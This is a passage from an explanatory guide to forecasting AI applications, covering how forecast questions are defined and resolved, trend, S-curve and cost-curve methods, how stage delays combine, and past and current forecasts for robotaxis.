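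The term "Level 4" also has a weakness, because under J3016 the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and nobody measures it. LEAP's question about trips in vehicles "classified SAE Level 4 or above" therefore relies on companies' descriptions of their own cars. In its background note, LEAP told panellists that such vehicles require no human intervention while the automation is engaged, but it counted Waymo's cars in the starting figure. Any panellist who agreed with Brooks would have had to ignore either the note or the figure.

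### When an application's name changes meaning

Brooks also observed that the names of applications changed meaning while his predictions were still open. People originally imagined self-driving cars as privately owned family cars, but the phrase now usually refers to taxi services. A "flying car" used to be a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly, but the term now means an electric multi-rotor aircraft that works like an air taxi between fixed landing places.

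A change in what a term means can reverse the result of a forecast. Brooks predicted that US residents with enough money would not be able to buy a flying car before 2036. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran a story about the Pivotal Helix, headlined "I Test Drove a Flying Car. Get Ready, They're Here." The Helix is a one-seat electric aircraft priced at $190,000, and its maker was taking orders but not yet delivering. If deliveries begin before 2036, they will make the prediction wrong under the newer meaning of "flying car" but not under the older one.

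Brooks expects the same of humanoid robots. He thinks companies will replace their legs with wheels and their hands with simpler grippers, and still call them humanoid. In these examples, companies keep an attractive name and apply it to something they can build, which makes an optimistic forecast easier to fulfil over time. The AI effect makes such a forecast harder to fulfil, because people stop calling things "AI" once they work.

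The remedy is to describe the job and the equipment instead of relying on the name, and to cite a dated edition of any standard. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he checked how often SAE had changed its definition of Level 4 before he forecast robotaxi trips, because otherwise he would have been forecasting the definition as well as the technology. He concluded that the definition would probably stay the same.

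### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems had a deadline, a source and a judge. AI has now solved two of the problems, but how the question will officially resolve is still uncertain.

According to the published criteria, the answer is "Yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. Without a credible report from the Clay Institute, the answer is "No". The criteria do not require the institute to award its prize.

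Many forecasters assumed a stricter definition of "solved". Mayland took it to mean that the Clay Institute had applied its prize rules, which he summarised as publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. Since a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to qualify by the end of 2027, he put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The experts' medians for the same three years were 10%, 20% and 60%. LEAP reported that many people with low forecasts thought the two-year rule made both 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. That was too strong for 2030, because a solution published by late 2028 could still meet the deadline.

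The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that proving a result and winning the prize for it can be very different events. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The day after he announced the proof, two organisations that support the Lean language and its mathematical library endorsed it. However, TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge released it as code on his personal website, not as a research paper.

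Under the rules as Mayland describes them, the two-year wait has therefore probably not begun. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the prize could follow in mid-2029 at the earliest. The institute has awarded the prize for only one problem, the Poincaré conjecture, and the gap there was seven years. A similar gap would put the Riemann prize in about 2034, well after LEAP's 2030 deadline.

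Under the published criteria, a statement from the Clay Mathematics Institute could settle the matter much sooner. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026) described that problem as having "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". The update also said that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous, and defended an unhurried evaluation.

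The case for "Yes" is the stronger one, since the criteria ask for a report of a solution and not for a completed evaluation. But a careful judge could object that the Clay Institute was reporting an announcement without giving its own verdict. The choice has a large effect on the Brier scores:

| Forecast | Score if the answer is "Yes" | Score if the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' median for 2027, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
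| Mayland for 2027, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Experts' median for 2030, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland for 2030, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Mayland's 2% forecast will score either almost perfectly or almost as badly as possible, depending on how the Forecasting Research Institute interprets one phrase. One more sentence in the criteria saying whether a computer-checked proof is enough before any prize is awarded would have removed most of the doubt.

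Other forecasters answered different questions about the same problems. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, and the forecast stood at 38% in November 2025. The Navier–Stokes result fits that description well. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required both that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof has so far met neither condition, because Alpöge guided the search and no journal has published it. A prediction-market question, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, allows people to prompt the model and accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or official acceptance by the Clay Institute. Averaging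 these forecasts would combine different events, even though the questions' titles look alike.

### Signs that a question will fail

Most of these faults are visible before anyone makes a forecast:

- The key term is a label that people apply as they like. LEAP's panellists disagreed, for example, about whether older statistical methods could make a drug "AI-discovered".
- The background figures contradict each other. LEAP's question about jobs showed blue-collar employment rising from 4.07 million to 4.53 million, an increase of 11%, next to a stated increase of 2.67%. The percentage was right, and the second total should have been 4.18 million.
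- The answer could be either a probability or a share. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answer for the fastest one, 23%, as a 23% chance of that future. Someone who expects 23% of the votes to go to an option may be certain that it will lose.
- Silence counts as "No". If the source stops publishing, the forecasters who expected nothing to happen win by default. It is usually better to cancel the question or ask outside experts.
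- The event and its official recognition could fall on opposite sides of the deadline. These need separate questions with separate dates.
- The judge has a forecast to defend, or would gain from one of the answers.
- No evidence could settle it. LEAP's question about AI's overall effect on society by 2040 is of this kind, and the panel's organisers told people in advance that they would not resolve it. They offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.
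- Two forecasters read it differently. Murphy and colleagues left a question about AI tutoring in schools out of their analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation". A cheap test is to invent five possible outcomes, including awkward ones such as a taxi that asks remote staff for directions, and have two people rule on each without conferring. If they disagree on any of them, the question needs rewriting before it opens.

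## Building a timeline for one application

After defining the event, the forecaster has to estimate when it will happen. A working demonstration rarely leads straight to wide use. Engineers have to make the system dependable, a regulator may have to approve it, and customers have to want it. These delays have different causes, so it is better to estimate each one separately and then combine the estimates.

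### Five stages from demonstration to wide use

| Stage | It ends when | Evidence for the date | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system does the job in a test or demonstration | Test scores over time | Extending the trend |
| Reliability | Failures are rare and mild enough for real use | Failure rates in repeated trials and pilot schemes | Extending the failure rate to the level the job requires |
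| Permission | A regulator, insurer or employer allows the use | Draft rules, applications, past approval times | Base rates, adjusted by expert judgement |
| Production | Suppliers can provide enough at a price buyers will pay | Unit costs, factory capacity, orders | Cost curves |
| Uptake | Use reaches the threshold in the question | Share of trips, patients or firms | S-curves, with base rates from earlier technologies |

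Some applications skip a stage. A music generator needs no licence and no factory, so it can go from demonstration to millions of users in weeks. A robotaxi company has to complete all five stages, and may need to repeat the permission stage in each new state.

### Extending a trend in capability

The simplest way to date a capability is to assume that it will keep growing by the same proportion each year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe trend extrapolation as probably the most widely used statistical forecasting technique. If a quantity stands at y₀ today and has a doubling time of d, its value after time t is

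y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d),

and the time it needs to reach a target Y is d × log₂(Y/y₀).

The best-known AI example comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, summarise METR's original finding as a doubling every seven months since 2019. On that trend, a task that takes a person a 40-hour working week would come within reach after

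7 × log₂(40/2.28) ≈ 29 months,

or in early 2028.

METR (2026) says the error bars on its measurements have historically covered a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. If the doubling time is seven months, an error of a factor of two moves the forecast date by seven months. An error in the doubling time matters more, since a four-month doubling time would bring the 40-hour task within reach after about 17 months.

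Growth turned out faster than the seven-month trend. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Extending the trend from GPT-5 gives about 4.6 hours for that month. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and this model was the last on its chart in May 2026.

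Equal multiples of an AI time horizon don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes a person to its difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means forecasters should be careful about extending a trend from an easy part of the scale into a harder one.

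### From capability to reliability

Few employers would accept an assistant that failed half the time, so a 50% horizon is mainly useful for estimating when the capability stage will be reached. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks to see whether each model behaved the same way on repeated runs, handled small changes, could predict when it was likely to fail, and avoided serious harm when it did fail. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little.

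One of their measures shows how the two can differ. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

This gives 0 for a model that succeeds half the time, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 for one that always succeeds or always fails. If the model always fails a task, a company can plan to give that task to a person. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

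The reliability required depends on the job. For aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To estimate how long this stage will take, a forecaster needs the current failure rate, the rate the job allows, and the speed of improvement. If failures must become a thousand times rarer and they halve every year, the stage takes about ten years, because ten halvings reduce failures by a factor of 1,024. A system that looks nearly finished in a demonstration may still be a decade away from unsupervised use.

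### S-curves and the unknown ceiling

Adoption cannot grow exponentially for ever, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Forecasters often use the logistic curve instead, which is the most common S-curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth begins to slow.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this formula describes the past much better than it predicts the future. The growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Early data can therefore be used to estimate k, but they contain hardly any information about L or t₀.

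Suppose an application has a 1% share that almost doubles each year at first (k = 0.69), and its ceiling could be either 20% or 80%.

| Years from now | Share if the ceiling is 20% | Share if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| 8 | 18.6% | 61.1% |

No survey would reliably tell the two curves apart after one year, but after eight years one share is more than three times the other. The problem may be worse in practice, because early adopters of a technology often differ from later ones. Sandberg and colleagues show that if growth slows only near the ceiling, forecasters cannot tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with perfect early data.

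Fitted curves also often put the ceiling too low, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as they can, according to the survey of methods *Forecasting* (2020). Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had already been at least ten times as many cases.

An S-curve fit by Ge and colleagues illustrates the danger of using too few points. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, and its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. The curve matched the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But it had an extra parameter, and they fitted it to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR used the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair.

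A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint, so a curve passing close to its 2 hours 17 minutes must have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is almost twice that ceiling. Ge and colleagues had presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. They were right that 15 data points could not rule it out, though the same points could not establish it either.

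If the ceiling is unknown, the forecaster should choose several possible values, give each a probability, and combine the resulting forecasts. For robotaxis, a low ceiling might represent service only in large cities with mild weather. The combined forecast is still uncertain, but it doesn't depend on a ceiling that the fitting program produced and nobody examined.

### Cost curves

Cost often determines when a product can move from a pilot scheme to mass production. Forecasters mainly use two rules for it. A generalised version of Moore's law assumes that cost changes by a constant proportion each year:

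p(t) = p₀e^(μt),

where μ is negative if the cost is falling. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience instead of time. After producers have made x units in total, the cost of the next one is

C(x) = C₁x^(−w),

so each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a share of 1 − 2^(−w). With w = 0.32 the cut is 20%. If the thousandth sensor costs $1,000, the eight-thousandth, three doublings later, would cost about $512.

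To use Wright's law, a forecaster must first predict how many units producers will make. If total production grows steadily at a rate g, cost falls at a rate of w × g a year, and Wright's law gives the same forecast as Moore's law. A study by Béla Nagy and colleagues, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Averaging the two forecasts therefore does little to reduce the error. Wright's law is more useful when production is about to change suddenly, for instance because a company is opening a large factory.

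### How far wrong cost forecasts go

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain a cost forecast should be and tested the answer on past technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The effect of each shock persists, so one that raises cost this year also raises the starting point for every later year.

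Suppose that a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate over τ years, which adds a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also imprecise, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies this error by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. If the shocks are independent, the total is

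variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The algebra is correct. The number m counts changes, not prices, so six annual prices give m = 5. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record, which multiplies the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The table gives the resulting typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 16 past changes |
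|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

When a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, imprecision in the estimated drift adds more to the error than new shocks do. This is a serious problem for new AI applications, which seldom have more than a few years of comparable figures.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then used five consecutive yearly changes in cost to forecast later costs that were already on record, and compared each forecast with the actual cost. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

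The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. A typical error was therefore about 1.4 times the predicted size. The explanation that Farmer and Lafond tested was that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. They added a persistence parameter θ, which changes the variance to

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

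With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at almost every horizon. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because this value was chosen to fit the same errors.

We can check the whole method against Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels. They had 33 yearly price changes, an average fall of about 10% a year and K = 0.15, and they forecast 17 years ahead, from 2013 to 2030. The expected change in the logarithm of the price is −1.7. The corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 1.03, so the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%, as they report. The simpler formula gives a standard deviation of 0.76 and a chance of 1.3%.

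These tests probably make technology look a little more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the 13 they left out was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They also tested only costs, so their results do not show how well the formula works for test scores or adoption.

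### Base rates, experts and company targets

Regulatory approval rarely follows a trend that can be extrapolated, so a forecaster can instead look at how long the same regulator took over similar applications, using the full spread of those times as well as the median. If the regulator has never handled anything similar, the forecaster has to use a looser reference class, such as new kinds of vehicle or medical device, and allow for more uncertainty.

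Earlier technologies also provide base rates for uptake, but their S-curves are hard to compare. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) points out that nobody can reliably estimate a curve's steepness without data on most of the adoption process, and that technologies level off at different levels of adoption. The paper instead measures how long adoption takes to rise from one stated level to another. A robotaxi forecaster could do the same and find out, for example, how long earlier transport services took to go from 1% of trips to 10%. Including only services that reached 10% would be misleading, because the failures belong in the reference class too.

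Experts can consider things that are missing from past data, such as a new law or a planned factory. But Farmer and Lafond warn that experts often share the same information, follow one another, or have a stake in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical methods.

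Dan Mayland's robotaxi forecast combines the two. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that he first looked at how quickly other technologies had spread and judged that robotaxis were near the start of the steep part of their S-curve. He then considered factories, investment and regulation. Finally he carried out a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. His forecast might have been too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla turned its existing cars into robotaxis, or too high if an accident caused a backlash. When a share is doubling every year, one year without growth halves the final figure, which would cut his 2030 forecast from 17.3% to about 8.7%.

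It is more reasonable to place a company's target near the early end of the range than to treat it as the company's forecast. The company is trying to meet that date, usually on the assumption that nothing important goes wrong, and may also use it to attract investors or motivate staff. It also helps to check how late the company was with previous targets. A firm that has usually taken twice as long as it announced probably needs four years for a two-year plan.

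What companies say is also useful evidence, because their leaders know about unpublished work. At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland had to decide how seriously to take this, and it influenced his 40% forecast for 2030 more than anything else. Hassabis's timing was close, but OpenAI rather than DeepMind announced the Navier–Stokes result, about 20 months later.

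### Why median delays do not add up

After dating each stage, it is tempting to add the medians. This usually gives too early a date. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an application still has to go through reliability, permission and production, one after the other. Each stage has a median of two years, and its chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has already lasted. The chance that a stage finishes within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35. A quarter of such stages take more than four years, and one in eight takes more than six.

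If the three delays are independent, the chance that all of them are over by year t is

1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt + (λt)²/2).

The chance of finishing all three stages within six years is only 34%. It reaches 50% after 7.7 years, which is the median of the total. This is longer than the six years given by adding the stage medians because the delays are skewed. A stage can finish at most two years earlier than its median, but it can finish ten years later. Each stage takes about 2.9 years on average, and averages can be added, so the average total is 8.7 years.

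Estimating a date for only the first stage is a worse error, and an easy one to make because that stage usually has the best data. In this example, it would give an answer of two years, but the chance of completing all three stages by then is 3%.

Stages can overlap. For instance, a company may build its factory while the regulator considers its application, and the review then adds time only if it takes longer than the construction.

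| Arrangement | Median total | Chance of finishing within six years |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 7.7 years | 34% |
| Reliability first, then permission and production together | 6.3 years | 46% |
| All three together | 4.6 years | 67% |

Even when all three stages start at once, the median time to finish them all is more than twice the median for a single stage, because the application isn't ready until the slowest stage is finished.

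Delays are rarely independent. A serious accident, for example, could hold up both permission and investment in production. In the extreme case, where three consecutive stages always run early or late together, the median total is exactly six years, but the slowest tenth of cases take more than 19.9 years, compared with 15.4 years if the stages are independent. A shared cause can therefore shorten the median total and still make a very long delay more likely. The easiest way to combine the stages is to have a computer draw a random length for each one several thousand times and look at the spread of the totals.

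### Separate timelines in Epoch's "AI in 2030"

*AI in 2030* (2025) is a useful example because it gives software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction separate timelines. Google DeepMind commissioned the report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The report first examines whether investment in AI and the supply of data, chips and electricity can keep growing until 2030. It concludes that they can, and that the largest models of 2030 will probably use about 1,000 times as much computing power in training as those of 2025. Its forecasts for each field depend on this growth.

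To extrapolate a benchmark, Epoch AI kept only the scores that were records when they appeared. It rescaled them so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant a perfect score, fitted an S-curve to them over time, and drew a 90% prediction interval around it. An S-curve is better justified here than in forecasts of adoption, because the highest possible score on a test is usually known. But nobody knew the maximum for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks of about eight hours each, so Epoch AI had to assume one. Errors in a test's answer key can also make a perfect score impossible.

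| Field | What Epoch AI expected from the trends | Main obstacles to use |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | AI solves SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027 | People may still have to supervise open-ended work |
| Mathematics | AI solves FrontierMath as early as 2027 | Tests differ from mathematicians' daily work; checking may require formal proofs |
| Molecular biology | AI solves a test of how molecules bind to proteins within a few years, and open-ended questions about laboratory methods by 2030 | Errors are hard to check, specialist data are scarce, and experiments take time |
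| Weather prediction | AI already matches or beats traditional methods over periods from hours to weeks, and keeps improving | Rare events provide little data; users must change how they make decisions |

The method works only once scores have begun to rise, because a test on which every model is still guessing has no trend to extend. Some abilities had no test at all. Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without help, and could say only that this was plausible before 2030; AI agents did it in 2026.

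Epoch AI separated desk research from experimental work because computers can speed up only part of an experimental project. A program can write software, run it and learn from the result within minutes. In drug development, AI may find a promising molecule sooner, but people still have to test it in the laboratory and then in patients. Trials and approval typically take about eight years. Epoch AI therefore worked backwards from 2030 and concluded that the drugs approved that year were probably already in trials in 2025. AI models released after 2025 could hardly change the number of approvals in 2030, however quickly their scores rose.

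For the later stages, Epoch AI rated how serious four problems would be in each field: reliability, changes to working practices, cost and specialist data. It thought reliability was unlikely to be a long-term obstacle because tests showed it improving. But Rabanser and colleagues measured only small gains in reliability, which suggests allowing more time, especially in biology, where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

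It was also optimistic about cost, since the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling at least tenfold a year. None of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied improved nearly that fast. The fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 57% cheaper each year. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, so the price of AI is probably harder to predict than their typical results imply.

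The ratings show where delays are likely but not how long they will last. To turn one of these timelines into a date for wide use, a forecaster would have to estimate the missing stages from base rates. Epoch AI offers a base rate for the economy as a whole. Companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in information technology in 1999, and online sales took about a decade to reach a similar level.

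## Self-driving cars: past forecasts and a worked forecast for 2030

Self-driving cars have the best data of the three example domains and a long history of missed dates. The missed dates show which stages of a timeline people tend to leave out. The trip counts let us check LEAP's forecast for 2030 against what has happened since the panel made it.

### What executives promised

Brooks keeps a table of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier. On 1 January 2026 he reported that none of the eighteen had come true, even late.

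Three announcements from 2016 are typical of the period. On 16 August Mark Fields, then chief executive of Ford, said the company would have a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. On 18 September John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, wrote in his essay *The Third Transportation Revolution* that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. A month later Elon Musk told reporters that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls.

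Fields predicted deployment, Zimmer predicted adoption and Musk predicted a capability. Musk's target should have been the easiest to meet, because a company can choose the day and route of a demonstration and try again if it fails, but Tesla still missed it. Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the firm developing its self-driving system, in October 2022.

All eighteen predictions failed, which is strong evidence against promises of this kind. If each had an independent 15% chance of coming true, the chance of all eighteen failing would be 0.85^18, or about 5%. But the predictions were not independent, since the executives were watching the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors. Brooks also judged the predictions himself, and he doesn't count Waymo's service as driverless. A more lenient judge might have given some credit for the later dates.

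Some outside researchers were just as optimistic. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported a forecast that shared self-driving electric cars could account for around a quarter of all miles driven in the country. That is far more driving than LEAP's 20% of ride-hailing trips. Americans take about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. At five miles each, these come to roughly 25 billion miles a year, less than 1% of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive.

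More recent expert forecasts have slipped too, but by much less. McKinsey's *Where to next*, a survey of people who work on autonomous vehicles, gives 2030 as the expected date for large-scale robotaxi service around the world, one year later than the 2023 survey did. Dates for most other uses slipped by one to two years.

### Forecasting contests with short deadlines

Forecasters did better when they answered narrow questions with deadlines a few months away. The Program on Vehicle and Mobility Innovation's *2016 Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge*, run from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, attracted 1,530 forecasters to 13 questions about electric and self-driving cars. Three of the four self-driving questions had outcomes that indicated rapid progress. The fourth was whether Google would announce public testing of its fully autonomous cars before 2017. Google announced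 it on 25 April 2017, less than four months after the deadline.

So progress over the next few months was fast, even though executives that year were making promises they would miss by years. Companies were moving quickly through the capability stage, and the executives assumed that reliability, permission and production would come just as quickly.

*Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) describes a second contest, which ran from July 2017 to August 2018. This time five of the eight self-driving questions resolved against progress. On six of the eight, the crowd had leaned towards optimism for the first half of the question's duration. It gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, largely because the company seemed so committed, then lowered the figure to zero as the deadline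 approached. In January 2018 it gave a 90% chance that California would receive fewer than ten reports of collisions involving self-driving cars in the first half of the year, but the state received 26.

The crowd's worst result on self-driving cars came from a question on whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. The crowd's forecast had fallen from about 75% to 15% when the organisers ruled that the answer was "Yes", for a Brier score of 0.72. Their rules counted rides for members of Waymo's early rider programme and allowed a safety operator anywhere in the car except the driver's seat. Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until October 2020. If the question had required such rides, the same 15% forecast would have scored 0.02.

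Kapoor and colleagues note that the crowd was on the right side of 15 of the 17 questions by the time they closed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the answer to a question is often obvious in its last weeks. But the contests made people revise their forecasts, which the executives had no such reason to do.

### What the early forecasts left out

A car can handle ordinary traffic well and still be far from ready, because there are so many kinds of unusual situation that a car meets one often, even though each kind is rare. Suppose there are a thousand kinds and a car meets each once in 100,000 miles. It will meet one of them every 100 miles on average. If engineers solve a hundred of them, it will still meet an unsolved one about every 111 miles. A demonstration on a prepared route provides almost no evidence of how well a car handles these situations.

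One rare event can also stop a company's growth. Cruise was the first company to run a regular robotaxi service in the centre of a major US city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. A forecaster who extrapolated Cruise's growth in the summer of 2023 would have predicted a larger service at the end of 2024, by which time it had closed.

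Many early forecasts also treated the launch as a single event, but a company has to map each city, get permission, build depots and hire staff, and the rules differ from state to state. California requires several permits and regular reports, while Texas requires much less. Goldman Sachs says higher levels of automation have come more slowly than it forecast in 2022, partly because of constraints in the technology.

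The third omission was the cost of the people who support driverless cars. According to Brooks, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The company also has to pay staff to clean and charge the cars, and remote assistants to advise them.

This expense now looks smaller than sceptics feared. *Analyzing the impact of AI on profit pools* (Chang, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), a Goldman Sachs research note for investors, reports that Waymo typically has about 70 remote assistants on shift for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Pony AI, a Chinese operator, has reached about one for every 30 in some places. But the note's cost model assumes only six cars per operator in 2025, rising to 26 in 2035. The model may include more kinds of staff, or its assumptions may be too cautious.

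California's data partly answer Brooks's question about how often the cars need help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026, or about one for every 206 miles. Brooks had repeated a belief that the cars call for help every few miles. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the cars may sometimes get advice without stopping. The stops come to about 73 an hour across the state, which 70 people could handle easily on an average day. The difficulty comes on days like the San Francisco power cut, when thousands of cars request help at once. The rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so Waymo may need to keep adding assistants as its cars drive more miles.

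### How many miles it takes to prove safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, explained another source of delay. They asked how many failure-free miles self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they fail no more often than human drivers.

Suppose that cars fail at a rate of R per mile, and that failures are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−Rn). To be confident at level C that the true rate is below R, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

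n = −ln(1 − C) / R.

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, a rate R of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive −ln(0.05)/R miles without a death. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, that is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

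| Type of failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A test of 275 million miles is enough only if no one dies during it. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, the distance over which about 96 people would die at the human rate. After a major change to the software or sensors, the earlier miles might no longer count.

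By this calculation, a company cannot drive far enough before launch to prove that its cars cause fewer deaths, so a regulator has to allow some service on weaker evidence. Miles accumulate quickly after launch. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in just over two years.

Waymo can produce evidence sooner by comparing events that are more common than deaths. Chang and colleagues cite the company's figures of 83% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer crashes with an injury than a human benchmark. They also cite an earlier study by the insurer Swiss Re, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The insurance evidence is valuable because the claimants have no stake in making Waymo look safe.

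These differences are too large to be luck, and they make it very likely that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the roads they use. They do not show that other companies' cars are safer too, or that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes or are safer in snow. Waymo opened in Denver on 1 September 2026, so evidence on snow is only now arriving.

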